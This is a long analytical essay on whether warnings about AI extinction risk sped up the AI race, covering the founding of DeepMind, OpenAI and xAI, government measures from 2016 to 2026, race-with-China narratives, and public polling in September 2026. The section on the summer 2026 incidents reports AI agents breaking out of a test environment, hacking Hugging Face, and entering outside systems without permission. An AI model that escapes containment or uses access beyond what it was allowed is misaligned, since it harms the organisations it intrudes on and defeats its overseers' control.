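Musk's company xAI is harder to interpret. He co-founded it in March 2023, the same month that an open letter he signed called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he hadn't disclosed his plans for xAI, and he answered that the call for a pause was "just an open, non-binding letter" signed by hundreds of other people, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial. The judge told Musk's lawyers that their client was entering the same business "despite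 these risks".

Musk may have sincerely wanted everyone to stop, and decided to compete in case they didn't. He may also have seen that a pause would help him catch up, since a new company had no model near the limit. Electrek offers a financial explanation for starting xAI. Musk had sold so much Tesla stock to buy Twitter that his stake fell from about 23% to 13%, so he stood to gain less from AI built at Tesla than from a new company he controlled. He also complained that ChatGPT was too "woke". By 2023 Musk had been warning people about AI for years, including President Obama in 2015, so xAI isn't evidence that a warning recruited a newcomer. It does show that a person can spread warnings and race at the same time.

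### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Altman made the best-known claim that warnings sped up AI. On 3 February 2023 he tweeted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when few people took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

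The claim about DeepMind has independent support. The claim about OpenAI is plausible, but Musk credits Page, and Bostrom's book may have mattered more than anything Yudkowsky wrote. Altman may also have wanted to provoke a critic. Yudkowsky had publicly attacked AI developers two months earlier, and Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

Yudkowsky said on a podcast that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created, according to Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), which appears to repost a newspaper feature. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wants AI progress to stop almost entirely.

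His influence is also poor evidence about the effect of warnings, because he was once an enthusiast. He founded his institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence and only later concluded that it would probably kill everyone, a change of mind the New Statesman describes as dramatic. Some of the people he interested in AGI may have responded to his excitement about what it could do, as Legg responded to Kurzweil's.

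### ChatGPT and Google

Google had heard plenty of warnings by 2022. It owned DeepMind, which had a safety group, and Musk had argued with Page in person. These warnings didn't stop Google from developing AI, but there is little sign that they sped it up. *Book review* describes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as a bit short-sighted about AI's potential around 2017.

That changed when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman introduced it as "an early demo" with many limitations, and Willison (2026) recalls a report in *Forbes* that the company nearly didn't release it. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", and in April 2023 they merged the company's two main AI laboratories under Hassabis. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby, adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for a gradual release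 of AI crumbled once consumers embraced ChatGPT.

ChatGPT therefore did more to speed up Google in five months than years of warnings had. This makes sense, because people who hear a warning have to imagine what AI could do, while ChatGPT let them see it and also threatened Google's business. Altman later said he lost the most sleep over the idea that OpenAI might already have done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT. *AI #16*, which quotes him, says OpenAI's general path was more likely to be a mistake, unless the problem with ChatGPT was that it got everyone excited about AI.

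However, ChatGPT was partly a result of the warnings, which had contributed to OpenAI's founding. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was not about to launch it. So two companies founded partly out of fear of AI were already competing before Google joined in. A critic of warnings can fairly attribute some of ChatGPT's effect to them.

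### What would have happened anyway

Legg thinks DeepMind accelerated AI, but perhaps only a little. He told Patel that the field was much bigger than one company and that researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has had it too. He also pointed to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition systems. It did a lot to attract investment, and DeepMind had nothing to do with it. A founder who helped create a danger has an obvious reason to believe that others would have created it anyway, but Legg's examples are good.

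Curiosity also kept people working on AI after they had heard the warnings. In an exchange that Mallaby quotes, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he was doing the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorize people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Early funding was harder to replace than scientific ideas. An introduction to Thiel was valuable in 2010 because few investors would pay for research on general AI. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind, partly because he thought it had become too mainstream. The reviewer of Mallaby's book finds that reason bizarre, but within about a year Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy the company. Without Yudkowsky's help, DeepMind might have started a few years later, or its founders might have joined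 a large company instead.

The warnings probably had their greatest effect on the number of competitors. Sutskever and his colleagues would have worked on AI somewhere, most likely at Google or Facebook. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they became rivals of their former employers, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams make a race more dangerous. Mallaby is inclined to think a race was inevitable, partly because of competition with China. The reviewer disagrees because Altman and Musk seem to have started one for reasons unrelated to China.

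The world might not have been safer without OpenAI. Google might have moved more slowly with fewer rivals, but it would have had far more control over a dangerous technology, and one of its founders apparently didn't mind if AI replaced humanity. Musk and Altman's worry was reasonable, though their solution added to the competitive pressure on everyone.

These founding stories also come only from people who started AI companies. People who read *Superintelligence* and decided not to start one rarely have to testify about that decision, so court records mostly leave them out. A new warning also could not easily have the effect that those of 2010 to 2015 had, because billionaires already know that AI might be important.

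### Safety researchers

The same warnings also persuaded people to work on making AI safe. Legg recalls that in about 2013 DeepMind's first safety researcher would only agree to work part-time because, although he had already published on the subject, he feared that giving up other AI research would damage his career. Legg thinks that having a safety group at the first AGI company made the field more credible. By the time of his interview, DeepMind was testing models for dangerous capabilities and studying how they work internally, which supports his view.

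Without the warnings, somebody would probably still have built advanced AI, but with fewer safety researchers involved. Those researchers can prevent little if managers ignore their results, and concern about AI produced safety staff more reliably than it gave them the power to stop a launch. OpenAI's founders planned bylaws requiring its board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman pressed Google to accept an ethics and safety board, but according to *Book review*, he lacked the political skill to succeed.

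### Is talk of doom sales talk?

Heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while raising enormous sums, so some people suspect the warnings are advertising. The political scientist Ian Bremmer made this argument for GZERO Media in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He thinks the companies have some legitimate concerns, but also an interest in making their models sound all-powerful before they sell shares to the public. He adds that a slowdown would suit them because they are struggling to finance and build data centres.

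On this argument, a company's boasts about its models are advertising, and its requests to slow down show that it is short of data centres. Together, these two explanations can account for almost anything a company might say. Both may be true, but then we can't judge from the company's statements whether it is sincere.

The founders' statements from before they had anything to sell are more useful. Legg gave his extinction estimates when DeepMind was a year old and had no product. In a private email, Altman discussed whether anyone could stop AI. The founders therefore did not invent the fear to sell shares. But the OpenAI emails also show them using their mission to recruit staff, so the theory that the warnings are sales talk is partly right about recruiting researchers.

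The evidence that warnings attracted investors is less convincing. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia makes AI chips, so both could judge demand for AI from their own sales. Years of warnings didn't put these investors off, but their investment doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

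Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, describes Andreessen, a leading investor, as furious at the AI "doomer" movement. If warnings of doom reliably raised the value of AI companies, an investor in technology start-ups would have less reason to complain. But he may expect the warnings to help the largest companies by leading to rules that small ones can't afford to follow.

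Claims about who will win are more likely to attract money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and prominent critic of unsafe AI, told the jury in Musk's case that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage", according to ABC News. In context, he was warning about companies racing to develop AGI, but an investor could easily take his statement as a reason to buy shares in whichever company is ahead.

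Warnings can also be expensive for the companies that make them, because courts and regulators can hold the companies to what they said. Musk's lawsuit relied on OpenAI's promises to build AI for humanity's benefit rather than for profit. He sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and another founder, and a halt to the company's for-profit conversion. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* called the case an existential threat to OpenAI. A company that wanted only publicity could have chosen a message with less legal risk, although the jury rejected Musk's claims after just two hours. Regulation could cost the companies far more, but only if governments respond to the warnings with binding rules.

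## Government responses to AI warnings from 2016 to August 2026

Warnings about AI have so far led to few binding rules. Between 2016 and August 2026, governments took some steps to make AI safer and others to speed up its development, often within the same year. A warning, a demonstration of what AI could do, or corporate lobbying could have prompted any given step. These often came within months of each other, so dates alone are not enough to identify the cause. It also helps to know what officials said at the time and whether the measure addressed the danger described in the warning.

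| Date | Measure | Main aim | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Speed | AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go |
| October 2022 | US limits on selling advanced chips to China | Lead over China | Advice from a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head |
| April 2023 | British AI taskforce with £100 million | National capability, then safety | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter |
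| October 2023 | US order on reporting safety tests | Safety | ChatGPT and the extinction statement |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Speed | The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and company lobbying |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Safety | A vetoed bill and an expert report |
| June 2026 | US voluntary review of new models | Safety | Anthropic's Claude Mythos |

### The 2023 letters and the Bletchley summit

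In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. None of the leading companies stopped, and no government forced them to. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

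Britain offers the best evidence that these warnings influenced a government. In late March 2023, a British policy paper on AI mentioned existential risk only briefly, calling it high in impact but low in probability. ChatGPT had been out for four months and GPT-4 for two weeks, so seeing what they could do had not made ministers treat extinction as urgent. Seven months later, Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that when the biggest developers gave such warnings, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models for dangers.

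However, some of the British response, including plans for a safety summit, began before the extinction statement appeared. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May 2023, asked why they had signed a worrying declaration about AI, and invited them to the summit, planned for November. By TIME's dates, the meeting took place about a week before the statement came out, so Sunak may have seen an early copy, or TIME's two unnamed sources may have misremembered.

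In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce whose original job was to strengthen Britain's own AI capability. Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce in June, and its emphasis moved to safety. Hogarth, an investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. The warnings thus seem to have influenced how Britain used the money more than its decision to spend it.

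Sunak's speech also included plans to speed up AI. He promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". The warnings can't have prompted the supercomputer plan, because the government had announced most of the money in its March budget, before either letter.

Policymakers were in "a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The summit took place that November at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. According to the Institute for Government, it also produced an international advisory panel, a scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a series of further summits. None of these placed binding requirements on companies. *Advice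 Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter about a job Sunak took after leaving office, calls him the "driving force" behind the summit, so a different prime minister might have done much less in response to the same warnings.

The AI Safety Institute became a serious organisation with little power. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three leading models that companies had not yet released, but it relied on companies to cooperate. TIME reports that British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and dropped the request when the companies refused. The institute often didn't publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them.

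In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the testing continues. The US government set it up under Biden to mirror the safety institutes abroad, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Trump's administration renamed the American institute, where the testing takes place, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain also renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security".

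Support for regulating AI also grew among local politicians over the same period. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials from American counties, cities and towns in spring 2022 and another 500 or so a year later. Support rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI to have a bad overall effect by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

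The second survey ran in May and June 2023, just after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT was the most likely cause of the change but can't rule out others. The laws that followed mostly addressed other dangers. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, and 14 became law. Many of those dealt with specific problems such as privacy, police use of AI and fake videos in election advertising.

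### California's two bills and the Senate vote

California came closest to turning the extinction warnings into binding law. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to guard against catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them if their negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, and he worried about slowing innovation.

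Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, citing their report. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't make developers liable for a catastrophe, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for a company like OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in 2026. A warning came first, company lobbying helped to defeat the strict version, and an expert report made a weaker one acceptable. Newsom signed it 28 months after the extinction statement.

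In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal to bar states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to drop it, said the ban would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Many governors and state attorneys general also opposed the ban because they wanted to keep their own powers. These arguments had little to do with extinction. The vote therefore supports the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to campaign on everyday harms, though it only preserved the states' right to make rules and created no new ones.

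Its effect was also limited. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, notes that Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislators from passing one.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Over the next ten months, the federal government's most formal step on the most advanced models was a voluntary review.

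### Claude Mythos and the voluntary review

That review followed a capability demonstration in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. O'Brien reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) that the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's leaders. Plans for a presidential order followed.

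*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the draft order as about as modest as such an order could be. It would have let companies choose to show the government a new model up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

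Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump had spoken in the previous hours with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and his adviser David Sacks. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". According to Fortune (2026), Sacks believes the United States is in a potentially existential race with China and that regulation could make it lose. But the industry was divided, and Semafor reports that OpenAI supported the order.

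Trump signed a new version on 2 June. It kept the review voluntary but gave the government 30 days instead of 90. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

This episode counts against both campaigners and their critics. Within two months, one AI model led an administration that disliked AI regulation to adopt a safety measure, which three years of warnings had not done. The word "doomer" had become an insult that opponents could use against even a mild proposal, as Leicht feared would happen to a visible movement. But the demonstration of a powerful new capability led first to a safety review, not the crash programme that critics of awareness campaigns would expect.

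Days before the cancelled ceremony, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters also jointly and publicly asked for compulsory testing. They didn't get it, but they gave the president a political reason to return to the subject.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, a board game with a large following in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's top player. The Chinese government's plan for AI is dated 8 July 2017. Officials can't have written it in the six weeks after the second match, so the first match is the more likely influence. The Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the Obama administration had also begun work on a federal AI policy in 2016, which gave Beijing another reason to pay attention.

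China's plan shows little sign of influence from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was already available. The plan set targets for industry and research, aimed for world leadership by 2030, and promised new laws and ways to assess AI's safety. Critics of warnings can still point to an indirect link, because DeepMind's victory at Go impressed China, and the company got its first money partly through people who were warning about AI. But the victory could impress China without anyone mentioning extinction.

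That September, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren, while encouraging them to study science, that whoever led in AI would lead the world. The remark was purely about the stakes of AI, and commentators have quoted it ever since as evidence of a race, but Russia has not become a serious competitor. A leader's dramatic statement about AI is therefore weak evidence that the leader's government is racing.

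### Who spread the story of a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to the 2017 Chinese plan. It draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and two colleagues, who argue that technology companies used the story of a race with China to win contracts and avoid rules.

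Some early promoters of the story of an AI race with China clearly stood to gain from it. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest with the space race. When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese companies. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much on AI. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from about $800 million to $1.8 billion.

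These examples show who gained from talk of a race, but not how much the talk contributed to those gains. The Pentagon had good reasons to buy AI regardless of what companies said about China. In a review of writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks find that officials and policy experts largely drive the idea because they see AI as vital to national security, while critics add that it also benefits technology firms and defence contractors. China had also published a plan to lead the world in AI, so companies were exaggerating a real rivalry.

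The claim that China is racing towards superintelligence is much less well supported. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the claim comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

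Talk of a race became common in Congress too. At a hearing in May 2023, Altman suggested that the government license the most powerful models. Two years later, he asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". At the later hearing, a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both said the United States had to beat China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

Politicians have heard about an AI race since 2017 from people who wanted to sell them software or escape privacy rules. Those people would have had the same reasons to talk about China even if nobody had ever warned about extinction. This weakens critics' charge that safety campaigners caused the race because their warnings led governments to see AI as a prize.

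The charge is stronger against some insiders who worried about AI risk. According to an article in Transformer, many people in Washington came to believe after ChatGPT that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. AI safety researchers had been discussing these ideas for years. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the 2022 limits on chip sales, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped run, funded two research centres that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article more believable here, since Transformer had little to gain by criticising it.

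Amodei has made the same argument in public, saying at an event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Limits on chip sales could reduce the danger if they gave the leader in the AI race time to be careful. They could also convince China that the United States means to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if that view takes hold.

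These people influenced policy mostly through government jobs, research centres and essays rather than campaigns aimed at the public. So Karnofsky's fear about national security officials looks better founded than the fear of warning voters.

### The harm done by talking about a race

A few months after China published its plan, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race carries dangers separate from those of a real race. Governments and companies that believe they are in a race, even wrongly, may cut corners on safety and regulation, and conflict becomes more likely. A country that speeds up because it wrongly believes a rival is racing gives that rival a real reason to speed up. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, similarly argued that the perception of a race could lead every country to use unsafe AI systems.

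Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh want researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation. This is hard because anyone who warns against a race has to mention it. A campaigner who says that "the race between America and China could kill us all" repeats the disputed claim that the two countries are racing. It would be more accurate, and probably safer, to say that a few companies, most of them American, are competing with each other.

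### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that it might soon automate AI research and produce superintelligence. He warned that nobody yet knew how to control such a system and that AI companies guarded their secrets badly. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" if China got there first. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supplies and expected the US government to take charge of the work.

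Safety was a serious part of Aschenbrenner's message about the stakes. He argued that a large American lead would itself help with safety, because a leader with time to spare can slow down at the most dangerous moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports that. In their two-team example, with enmity (how badly each team would take a rival's safe win) at 0.5, doubling the gap between the teams from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

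But the essays also described a Chinese victory as the end of freedom. If that persuaded both governments that losing would be as bad as a disaster, enmity would rise to 1 and the chance of disaster would return to 60%. If China then worked harder and brought the gap back to 0.2, the chance would rise to 80%, higher than at the start. A public call to build a decisive lead is therefore self-defeating if it makes both sides more afraid of losing or prompts the rival to catch up.

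Readers could also act on the forecast much more easily than on the safety warning. An investor who believed the forecast could buy shares in chip makers and power companies the same day, but had no equally simple way to make superintelligence controllable. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and has more than $1.5 billion in assets, according to Transformer. The essays may also have led some readers to take safety more seriously, but nobody has measured that.

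### From a Manhattan Project to the AI Action Plan

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Altman had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015, so the idea can't simply be credited to Aschenbrenner, who had made the same comparison five months before the commission did. Commercial interests may also have influenced the recommendation, since Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted it, advised the head of Palantir, a large defence software company. The commission's report offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI.

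An advisory body's recommendation that Congress create a programme to build AGI attracted a lot of attention, but Congress didn't create one. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research rather than to build AGI.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, mattered more. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists its three parts as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes its goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also kept some safety work by supporting research on controlling AI and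 testing models for national security risks.

The plan followed the release of a strong Chinese model and lobbying. On the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and he later called it a wake-up call. The day after the inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In March, OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked the government to protect AI companies from state laws. Warnings about extinction had little influence on the plan, since Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

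The administration's conduct suggests that it didn't fully believe in a race to superintelligence. Soon after publishing the plan, it moved to let American companies sell some advanced AI chips to China again, in return for 15% of the revenue. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), this angered national security experts. Supporters replied that it was better to have the world depend on American technology. That is a reasonable argument about trade, but a government that expected superintelligence to decide the future would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help build it.

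### Warning too early

In mid-2023, when the campaigns were at their most successful, some people who shared the campaigners' concerns worried that the campaigns had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would see AI's benefits and its ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. By 2028 the politicians who had spoken up might look silly, which would make them hard to persuade again just as the danger became serious. Others answered that AI would keep becoming more impressive, so few people would think the alarm had been unfounded. The reply was that useful, seemingly harmless products could still make people dismiss the danger.

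Events have supported both sides. By early 2025, American officials were openly contemptuous of safety warnings, sooner than people who worried about this had expected. But AI improved much faster than those people had assumed. Claude Mythos appeared less than three years after the extinction statement and frightened some of the officials' colleagues into action. If progress had been slow, the government might have remained contemptuous for much longer.

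The early warnings also left behind an institution that officials could use later. CAISI grew out of a safety institute that the Biden administration set up in 2023. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the model review in the draft 2026 order would have extended testing agreements that CAISI already had with AI companies. CIO Dive reports that CAISI signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Biden's compulsory reporting rules, which cost companies more, did not survive. So even when political interest fades, an early warning can be worthwhile if it creates an institution cheap and uncontroversial enough to last.

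A related idea from 2023 is the "risk awareness moment", the point after which the relevant people are worried enough about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident, a book or a campaign could bring one about. Different groups can reach it at different times, and some may never do so. An agreement between laboratories may require convincing only their leaders, while a costly national law may require convincing the public too.

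British ministers arguably had such a moment in 2023, and they chose to test models rather than restrict them. They had no tested plan for restricting AI, and they wanted its economic benefits. Such a moment can therefore achieve little if it comes before workable rules exist. Governments may also fail to act after one because they don't trust their rivals to act too, or because in learning how dangerous AI could be, they also learn how much they could gain from it.

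That last danger was probably greatest before ChatGPT, when few ministers knew what language models could do. A warning then might have given them a reason to invest that they wouldn't otherwise have had for years. By the time of the 2023 letters, anyone who had used ChatGPT had already seen a reason to invest. The letters could add that its makers were afraid of it, which gave ministers a reason for caution. "Situational Awareness" came later still, but it could considerably strengthen the case for racing, because it gave officials a date for AGI and told them that whoever built it first would win.

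## Public alarm in September 2026 and what followed

In September 2026, staff at a leading AI company said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and the heads of several companies called for slower development. This was the largest test so far of what public warnings do, because pollsters, legislators and rival governments all responded within weeks. But people were also reacting to AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers that summer and to an approaching American election.

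### From Hugging Face to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). On 1 September, OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning the model could open new routes to severe harm if misused or poorly controlled. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems without permission. Chen (2026) mentions both September disclosures in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*.

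Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes much of the thread he posted on X. He said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic understood the danger but raced anyway because it believed nobody else would act responsibly.

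Most of the thread was about risk. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone within the decade, and he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. But he also made claims about capability, describing coming systems that could hack anything and transform any field overnight.

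Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the posts in the thread, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million views. One person can view a post several times, so the number of readers was probably smaller.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

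On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing for limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment. No leading company had stopped training in response to the 2023 pause letter, so public agreement among four competitors was a real change.

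But according to Chen, who cites Reuters, Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing American companies' lead over China. He also said a Chinese advantage would endanger US national security, so readers of the essay learned what the leader in AI would gain as well as why they should be careful.

More campaigns followed, including one called Team Human. On 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Organisers could hardly have arranged such an event in a week, so Coxon's resignation probably didn't cause it but brought it more attention.

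### What people told pollsters

Four national polls of American adults came out of those weeks:

| Poll | Dates in September | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity |
| CBS News | 16–18 | Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
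| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 64% thought AI was developing too fast |

Politico's figure combines three answers from an online survey of 2,064 people by the research firm Public First. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Someone who chose "moderate" may still think extinction quite unlikely.

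Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern rather than likelihood, and a person can be very concerned about something with a 2% chance of happening. It found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults.

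Support for a halt depended on which alternatives the polls offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development, because AI was already "good enough", and continuing, because more advanced AI could bring great benefits, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing would probably accept a slowdown.

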